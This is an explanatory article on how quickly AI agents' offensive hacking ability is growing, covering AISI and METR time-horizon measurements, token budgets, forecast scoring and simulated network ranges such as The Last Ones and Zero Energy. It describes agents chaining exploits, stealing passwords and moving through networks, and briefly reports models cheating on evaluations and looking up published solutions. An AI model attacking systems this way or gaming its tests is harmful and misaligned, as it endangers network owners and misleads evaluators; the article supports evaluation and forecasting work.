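# How fast AI hacking ability is growing, and how forecasts about it have fared

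## What is being measured and forecast

AI hacking ability is how well artificial intelligence models can find weaknesses in computer systems, use them to break in, and take or change what is inside. Defenders use the same skill to find weaknesses so they can fix them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tracked this ability since 2023, and private security firms also test it. Officials, researchers and forecasters have made many predictions about how fast it will grow and how much harm will follow. Judging those predictions requires knowing roughly what an attack consists of, because a test often covers only a small part of one.

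### One intrusion from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, an attacker wants the designs of an engineering firm with forty employees. The firm has a website, a gateway through which staff log in from home, and a file server that holds the designs.

The attacker starts with reconnaissance, reading the firm's website and its employees' social media profiles, then running a program that lists which of the firm's machines can be reached from the internet and what software they run. The attacker learns that the gateway runs last year's version of its software. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on digital security, calls this stage the "survey" in *Common cyber attacks* (2016). The later stages in its simple model are delivery, breach and "affect".

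A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that someone can use to make a system do what its owner does not allow. Last year's version has one that lets an outsider skip the password check. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page for people who handle reports of flaws, counts configuration and design decisions among the causes, so even sound software can be vulnerable if someone sets it up carelessly. NCSC also counts user mistakes, such as an easily guessed password.

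To get in, the attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to gain access or control. How hard an exploit is to get depends largely on who else knows about the flaw. The gateway's maker published a fix months ago, but the firm never installed it. The flaw is therefore a known vulnerability (or "n-day"), and a working exploit may well be free to download. If the maker had not known of the flaw, no fix would exist, and it would be a zero-day. When NCSC described the market in 2016, zero-days sold for up to hundreds of thousands of pounds each. Once a zero-day becomes public, other people build reusable attacks from it, sometimes within a few days, and it still threatens every system whose owner has not installed the fix. Many of the flaws that attackers rely on most were zero-days before they became known vulnerabilities. CIR Magazine's *NCSC cyber warning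 over zero-day vulnerabilities* covers a list, by NCSC and foreign partner agencies, of the fifteen vulnerabilities that attackers most routinely exploited in 2023. Attackers had first used most of them as zero-days, compared with less than half in the previous year.

The attacker now has an ordinary user's rights on the gateway, but the designs are on another machine. Reaching them usually takes privilege escalation, which the US cyber security agency CISA describes as gaining higher-level permissions, and lateral movement, which means entering and controlling other machines on the network. The attacker finds an administrator's password saved on the gateway and uses it to log in to the file server, trying not to set off any monitoring. The attacker then copies the designs out, or encrypts the server and demands a ransom. Careful attackers remove their traces before leaving, and some attackers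 keep a way back in and sell it. The ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, published by the US non-profit MITRE, divides an attack more finely, into fourteen goals that run from reconnaissance to impact.

A break-in like this can fail at any step, and the firm could have stopped it by installing one update or noticing one odd login. But the attacker can try again or attack another firm. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by US experts, repeats an old complaint in the field that defenders have to protect everything all the time against attackers who need to succeed only once.

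### Agents, puzzles and practice networks

An AI model that only answers questions can help at each of these stages, for instance by explaining what a scan found. An agent, which is an AI model running in a loop with tools, can do the work itself. It can plan, act, see the result and continue without a person guiding each step. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold, and a good one makes a large difference to performance. In an experiment in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate on a set of hacking tasks with about 13% of the token budget that an unoptimised scaffold used. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the budget is a rough measure of the computation used.) A test score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the token budget, but forecasts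 about what "AI" will be able to do usually don't specify the scaffold or the budget.

Testers mostly give agents two kinds of exercise. A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. It corresponds to a single step in the story above, such as the flaw in the gateway. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent can try a whole multi-step attack. Experts build AISI's ranges from machines, services and vulnerabilities that form a chain, starting where the attacker first has access to the network. AISI uses ranges because even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks. This explanation comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI's report on a model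 that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026.

In both puzzles and ranges, the agent either reaches the goal or does not. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Alexander Martin, 2026) summarises an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, that attack work in general is like this. An exploit works or it fails, and automated tools handle that kind of signal well. Defence often has no such clear point of success, and a mistake can take down the system being protected. If Chismon is right, AI should improve faster at attack than at defence, and this should show up first on tests.

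### Four quantities that forecasts confuse

The growth of AI hacking can refer to any of four things. The first is ability in tests, measured by how agents score on hacking puzzles and in simulated networks. The second is ability against real defended systems, which means whether agents can get into networks that have current protections and people monitoring them. The third is how often criminals and spies use AI, and for what. The fourth is the damage to victims in lost money, data or days of work.

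Test scores are a loose guide to performance against real defences. The ranges that AISI used in April 2026 had no active defenders and did not penalise agents for actions that would trigger an alarm, so AISI could not say for sure whether Claude Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. Later tests have come closer to real conditions, but *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that AISI's hardest range to date, Zero Energy, still had no security team to respond and no real users. The security firm Irregular sets agents to attack real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium, 39% of hard and none in the top "elite" class. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that human labels of difficulty fit AI models only roughly. Martin reported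 that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. These cases show that agents can get into some real networks, but not how they would fare against good defences.

Attackers can make more use of AI even when its abilities have not grown. On 24 November 2026 NCSC announced a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quoted the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the tools gave attackers only what a typical attacker could already get. NCSC attributed the rise largely to the spread of agentic offensive frameworks, which are ready-made programs that let an AI model run large parts of an intrusion. These were often first written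 for authorised security testing, and attackers pair them with cheap open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The most useful thing to know here would be the uplift, meaning how much better an attacker does with AI than without it. Tests of agents working alone do not measure uplift, and Zorz noted that the Zero Energy test did not either.

Damage is tied even less directly to AI capability. The NCSC says harm depends on the attacker's capability and motive and on the openings a victim presents. Better AI adds capability, but the firm in the example would be harmed only if it left its gateway unpatched and someone wanted its designs.

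AI models' scores on hacking tests and the damage from hacking can change independently, as a hypothetical country illustrates. In the first year, the best model solves 5 of 100 test challenges, and criminals break into 200 firms at an average loss of £100,000, or £20 million in total. In the second year, the best model solves 50 challenges, but its developer gives access only to vetted defenders. Criminals keep using stolen passwords, and losses stay at £20 million. In the third year, the best score is still 50, but someone releases a free attack program online that works with an old downloadable model. Criminals use it to try stolen passwords at far more firms than they could by hand. They break into 2,000 firms, and losses rise to £200 million.

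By the autumn of 2026, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, which officials in Britain took as a sign that AI was uncovering flaws. Yet Martin wrote in late September that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, and in early November experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC's announcement about AI-assisted attacks three weeks later does not necessarily contradict this. If attackers use AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway, the share of attacks involving AI grows but the total does not. The total may also have begun to rise without victims noticing yet.

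### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast can be checked if it gives a clearly defined event, a date, a probability, and a source for deciding whether the event happened. Few public statements about AI and hacking include all four.

In November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in Britain over the next few months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The warning may be good advice, but nobody can score it as a forecast. Horne did not say which incidents count, how large a rise is unprecedented, or how many months he meant, and a "real prospect" of a rise is compatible with no rise.

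By contrast, an invented forecast on nearly the same subject can be checked by looking up one number: "The next edition of the UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey to appear in 2027 will put the share of businesses reporting a breach or attack in the previous twelve months at 50% or more. Probability: 15%." Forecasters can also start from past results. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* and the previous edition, the *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), both give 43%.

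The usual measure of accuracy for such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. At 15%, the forecaster scores 0.15² = 0.0225 if the share stays under 50% and 0.85² = 0.7225 if it does not. Someone who answers "50%" to everything always scores 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since events with a true probability of 15% happen about one time in seven, but an average over many forecasts distinguishes skilled forecasters from unskilled ones.

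Many official statements have only some of these parts. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, wrote of AI's effect on cyber operations that "The timeline is not years, it is months", which gives a rough date but no event. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a news release from November 2026, says Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This sets a deadline but gives no probability, and two honest judges could disagree about whether a failed attempt counts, or how much of the work AI must do before an attack is "AI-powered". The summary line of NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) includes a probability phrase ("highly likely") but no date.

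A forecast can be checkable without being informative about what one cares about. The breaches survey includes only attacks that organisations noticed and were willing to report, and the 2025/2026 edition warns that hidden attacks may make its figures too low. It would miss a thief who quietly copied our firm's designs. The 43% figure also doesn't distinguish a nuisance from a ruinous loss. Forecasters who want a quick and clean answer therefore tend to prefer test scores. But the National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive tasks, so a forecast about ability on tests has to name the particular test.

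### Movement since 2023

AI models have improved greatly on AISI's own tests. When the institute began its evaluations in late 2023, the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year's experience. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, puts the figure at 50%. It also reports that the length of task models could complete had grown from under ten minutes of an expert's time to over an hour. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later AISI measured Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on them at 73%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the latest result, from 1 December 2026. With their safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, even though its designers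 had deliberately included no way in.

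## The UK AI Security Institute's time-horizon measurements

AISI's time horizons measure the length of hacking task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the measure for software tasks in March 2025, and AISI applied the same method to hacking. The measure suits forecasting because it has no upper limit, whereas a test score can't rise above 100%. It also helps that most people have some idea of what an hour of expert work is.

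### How to calculate a time horizon

AISI first works out how long a human expert takes on each task in its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. Some involve reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and others involve attacking web applications. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Each model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

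Next, the testers fit a curve to each model's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. In a slightly simpler form, it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task of length t. The fitting procedure picks h and β separately for each model, so that the curve matches the model's successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from five minutes to ten is as large a step as going from five hours to ten.

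Suppose, as an invented example, that a model attempts five tasks ten times each:

| Expert time | Successes out of 10 | Curve with h = 60 minutes, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 9 | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 8 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 11% |

The curve fits well, and the 50% horizon is one hour. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which with β = 1 is 60 × 1/4 = 15 minutes. It would be 30 minutes with β = 2 and under four minutes with β = 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have very different 80% horizons, which AISI prefers to report.

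A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker can often try again after a failure, but with GPT-5 a second try would have helped mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

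### Eight months, then 4.7

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which published the figure, describes it as an upper bound, so the real doubling time could have been shorter. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI describes this as an acceleration, but part of the difference may come from the starting dates. The *Trends Report* series begins in early 2023, while the February estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared.

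Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI wrote in May that it could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

The difference between the two rates compounds quickly. AISI expected Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. If that horizon doubles every eight months, it reaches 16 × 2^(12/8), or about 45 minutes, after one year and about two hours after two years. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it reaches 16 × 2^(12/4.7), or about 94 minutes, after one year and about nine hours after two years.

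Both one-year figures turned out too low. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, put the 80% horizon of the best models at roughly two hours under the same token limit. The newest models in that analysis dated from April, only seven months after Sonnet 4.5. By then, the slower rate would have taken the horizon to 29 minutes and the faster one to 45. This is a rough check, since it starts from a single model and AISI may have fitted the curve slightly differently each time.

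Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion without using human completion times. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index includes AISI's own tests, so the two findings are not fully independent.

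### Peters, Lyptus and METR

Sean Peters, a software engineer, tried the time-horizon method on hacking tasks before AISI published any cyber horizons. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) draws 552 tasks from five collections, ranging from terminal commands that take an expert a second or so to a CTF challenge that took the fastest team 25 hours. From seven models released between 2019 and mid-2025, he estimated that the horizon doubled about every five months. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

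Peters paid for the tests himself and called the result a rough research note. Each model got one attempt per task and, on the CTF challenges, at most 15 or 25 tool calls. He gave the two oldest models a score of zero on every CTF challenge without running them. He estimated how long most tasks would take a human himself, with help from an AI model, relying on it more for harder tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini did better than the larger o3, which he attributed to noise. He also found models searching the web for published solutions and had to restrict their network access.

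In a November 2025 note, Peters pointed out that all the longer tasks in the first study were CTF challenges, which cover only a small part of real attack work. He and Jack Payne planned a larger study with real software vulnerabilities, repeated runs and time estimates from a professional. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit.

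Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, lists seven existing test collections that Lyptus drew on for its 2026 study, including the five that Peters had used. Ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates for 291 tasks. Lyptus found that time horizons doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019, and every 5.7 months for models since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, had 50% horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours, above both trend lines.

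METR's series measures mostly software engineering and machine learning, with some cybersecurity. METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's fit for the period since 2023 gave a doubling time of 129 days (about 4.2 months), with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

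| Series | Human times | Limit per attempt | Example of a horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (hacking) | Over a third timed, the rest estimated by experts | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8 months, then 4.7 |
| Peters (hacking) | Mostly estimated with AI help | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTFs | 6 minutes at 50% (best models of mid-2025) | About 5 months |
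| Lyptus (hacking) | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 3.2 hours at 50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| METR (mostly software) | Mostly timed | Token and time limits | 12 hours at 50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | About 7 months at first, now about 4.2 |

### Why the horizons differ more than the growth rates

The recent doubling times in the table are all between four and six months, but the time horizons range from six minutes to 12 hours. Much of that spread comes from whether the horizon is measured at 50% or 80% reliability. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 12 hours at 50% reliability and just over one hour at 80%.

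A model's time horizon also depends on whose completion times are used. For his hardest tasks, Peters used the time of the first team to solve the challenge in the original competition, and those teams are among the best in the world. METR pays skilled professionals who are new to each task, and it thinks they probably take longer than someone who already knows the system. If a champion needs ten minutes for a task that takes a contractor an hour, the same model will have a much shorter horizon when the champion's time is used. Peters thought this could explain much of the tenfold gap between his six-minute horizon and METR's horizon of about an hour for software tasks.

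He also suspected that hacking is harder for models. An attack can fail at a single wrong step and give little sign of what went wrong, whereas a programmer usually gets an error message and another chance. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 fit this explanation, since its horizon at a 50% success rate was nearly four times as long on METR's tasks as on Lyptus's. But the two groups also used different people and budgets, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to hacking being harder.

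None of this has to affect the doubling time. If every human time in a study is three times too long, every model's horizon is too, but the growth from one model to the next stays the same. So it makes more sense to compare growth rates across studies than horizons. Going from Peters's six-minute horizon in mid-2025 to Lyptus's three-hour horizon in February 2026 would be a thirtyfold rise in about eight months. With Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, horizons would grow less than threefold over that period. Most of the apparent rise must come from different tasks, different human times and larger budgets.

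The four studies' agreement on rates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. All four use METR's method and many of the same models, and Lyptus built directly on Peters's work.

### The token cap

AISI stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. In May it said that without the cap, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon, and that a fixed budget keeps results comparable over time. It also said that the capped results understate what the models can do.

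The token cap affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. An agent that fails a long task may simply have run out of tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) draws on results from ten models on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks. Each model attempted each task five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The testers told the agent whether it had solved the task, so it could keep trying after a wrong answer. The success rate rose steadily with the token budget, and according to AISI, about 8% of tasks needed 10 million tokens or more.

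Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' 80% horizon from about two hours to about 14. It also made the trend for models from the previous year about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones. If the doubling time at the lower budget were exactly 4.7 months, it would be just under three months at the higher one. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus saw a similar effect on a single model, GPT-5.3 Codex, whose horizon went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget rose from two million tokens to ten million.

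The doubling time for AI hacking ability therefore depends on the budget, even on one set of tasks. METR (2026) argues that a plain score is good enough when extra spending hardly changes it, but that a measure has to take spending into account when the returns are high. The returns are clearly high for hacking. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that results at large budgets show what well-funded actors could achieve, and results at small budgets show what people with fewer resources could. A forecast about criminals on a tight budget and one about a state's intelligence service might reasonably use different curves. In practice, the curves also move closer together as tokens get cheaper.

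### Too few long tasks

Only six tasks in AISI's suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The suite is therefore close to saturated for these models, meaning their scores are too high to tell the best ones apart. Testers need tasks long enough for a model to start failing in order to estimate its time horizon, and the suite has hardly any. The 14-hour estimate at the larger budget exceeds the longest task AISI listed in May, so it probably depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on any observed failure.

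AISI has timed experts only a few times on those six tasks, and human times are noisy. For its own software tasks, METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are the most likely to have times that are too high, because errors that inflate a task's time also make it look longer.

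Such errors distort the growth rate more when the series is short. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) argues that they matter little for the software trend, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. It acknowledges, though, that if METR has misjudged the longest tasks, it could also have misjudged the acceleration in 2025. AISI's recent trend is much shorter, so the same errors could distort it more. At 4.7 months per doubling, the horizon grows about ninefold in fifteen months. If the horizon at the end of that period were really half as long, because the long tasks are easier than the experts thought, the doubling time would be nearly seven months. When AISI left out any one model, its estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model, but it doesn't test the human times.

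The shape of the logistic curve can also distort the estimates. The curve implies that a strong model should almost never fail a very short task, but real models sometimes do, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only improve its record. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled. METR also found that other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. AISI's 80% figures could be too low for the same reason.

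Cheating by models, by contrast, makes measured horizons too long if testers miss it. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate.

Even a perfect measurement would cover only tasks like those in the suite. Neither AISI's narrow tasks nor its April 2026 ranges have defenders. The agents METR tested did worse on messier software tasks, where the goal was less clear and the situation less tidy, and an attack on a real company is messy in the same way.

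### Whether to extrapolate

The trend has held for a long time, which is a reason to extend it. When METR compared curves for models from 2019 to early 2025, an exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose growth rate would itself keep increasing. METR has seen no sign of the growth slowing. When people have extended older trends, later results have mostly exceeded them, as with AISI's two rates.

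The fitted curve describes only the average pace of past models under one test set-up. It doesn't explain what drove that pace, so it can't show when the pace will change. AISI warns that its exponential is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular level of ability.

Commentators disagree about whether growth will slow down or speed up. After METR revised its estimates in early 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, and could not keep up that pace once this training took up a large part of their computing budget. *Time horizon limitations* argues that there is a good case for growth eventually becoming faster than exponential, since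 an AI that could do anything a person can would have no limit on task length.

Long extrapolations are also very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's original trend reached a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. If the horizon doubles every 129 days from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, software agents would reach one working month around the middle of 2027. Peters wrote that his six-minute hacking horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years. At exactly five months per doubling, it would reach a 168-hour week in about four and a half years and a 40-hour working week in a little over three and a half.

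A projection of six months or a year is more defensible, provided it specifies the task suite, token budget and reliability level and includes a wide range. AISI's two rates gave 45 and 94 minutes for the same model and year, and the outcome was above both. An adequate range would have had to extend well past 94 minutes.

Even a careful projection of this kind is now hard to check. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and as of October 2026 its series had no entries for the newest models. As of 25 November, AISI's blog listed no estimate of the cyber doubling time newer than those from May and July. Longer tasks would help, but a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* expects them to become exponentially harder to build and time. Such tasks would also be less representative of real work, since few jobs of more than 16 hours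 are self-contained. Someone who predicted in May 2026 that the 80% cyber horizon would pass 24 hours by the end of the year could not test this on AISI's suite as it stood then, because its longest task takes 12 hours.

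## Simulated networks and hardened targets: from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Time horizons come from short, self-contained tasks, so they don't show whether an agent can complete a whole attack. AISI's cyber ranges test that more directly. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had completed a range for the first time, on a weakly defended network with a planted way in. By December, two models had taken over a much better protected network without one.

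### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network but no login details, and its goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI's experts designed a 32-step path to that data, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent has to exploit vulnerabilities, steal passwords, move between machines, reverse-engineer software and compromise the system the company uses to build its own programs.

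TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that averages 16 steps has probably done less than half the work. AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

Models were improving quickly at simulated network attacks before any of them completed one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites a March 2026 NCSC statement that the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated company attack to completing more than half of it in eighteen months. Within weeks of that statement, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones.

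| Reported in 2026 | Model | Full completions of The Last Ones | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – |
| July | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | – | 11 |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | At least 1 | 17 |
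| July | Leading US models | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

AISI's first report on GPT-5.5, which Willison (2026) linked to on 30 April, gave two completions in ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's May post on doubling times gave three. The difference means little with so few attempts. If GPT-5.5's true success rate is 25%, two and three completions are the most likely results.

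Mythos Preview's rise from three completions to six is also weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If both checkpoints (saved versions of the same model) had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more completions about one time in four. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the office part of that network, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

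AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times its cap on narrow tasks. The models got further the more tokens they used, right up to the limit, and AISI expects they would have continued past it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full run at only about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. On a range with no defenders, a failed attempt costs only money, so an attacker with a 30% success rate can run the agent again.

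By July, leading US models nearly always got close to the end. That month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the range. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it performed significantly worse than the best models. But it completed the attack, and the agencies judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. AISI had said almost the same of Mythos Preview three months earlier.

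GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan, because either would produce the same step count.

Other testers found the models less dependable when the targets had some protection. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open set of ranges with real web vulnerabilities and security software on the machines. The agents broke into web applications, advanced through internal networks and sometimes altered their attacks to get past the security software. They also overlooked less visible ways in, struggled with long attack chains after the initial break-in and left signs that a defender could have noticed, and their performance varied widely between runs. These results date from June, before OpenAI released the models that later solved Zero Energy.

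### A network with no planted way in

AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. It then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. NCSC reviewed the security design.

The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. As Zorz describes it, the network has three domains, for corporate, management and research systems, each with its own accounts and administrators. Staff log in through a single sign-on system, administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run security software.

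The more important change is that AISI planted no route to the goal in Zero Energy, as it had in The Last Ones. An agent could succeed only by finding something the designers had overlooked, and there might have been nothing to find. Tests by the consultancy Booz Allen from before GPT-6 Astra's release suggest how much this matters. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the models all scored near the maximum on a deliberately planted flaw, but nine leading models all scored zero on a real, unseen flaw in a large, widely used code library.

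Each agent in Zero Energy started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a network connection, but no login for the company's systems. It had to gain control of the Windows machines in the research domain and prove it by recovering the scrambled password of the domain's main administrator account. AISI told the agent this goal but gave it no guidance on how to achieve it.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra, tested from 10 to 13 November before its release, succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped it.

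GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two successful models, was also much more efficient. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed for each run of The Last Ones, so a larger token budget can't explain its success on a harder range.

Headlines mostly cited the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months that humans had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares breaking into a network with building one. AISI also can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Succeeding in all 12 runs doesn't imply perfect reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do so about one time in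 twenty.

The agents' methods surprised AISI as much as their score. The agents designed experiments to test hypotheses about the protected services, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. This drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges, where an agent could succeed by applying known techniques in the right order.

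AISI had also expected the range "to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post quoted by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. He gave no date or probability, so this can't be scored as a forecast, but AISI plainly underestimated how soon AI would beat the range. According to Thesis9, AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

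### How far the result carries over to real networks

The most awkward limitation is a mistake in the set-up. AISI meant the agents to start outside the protected part of the network and break in through outward-facing machines. A misconfigured router let the agents disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without compromising those machines. They still had no passwords, but in effect they started where an attacker would be after a successful break-in.

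The mistake affects the comparison with April less, because The Last Ones also starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. But it undercuts any claim that the models can break into a hardened company from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

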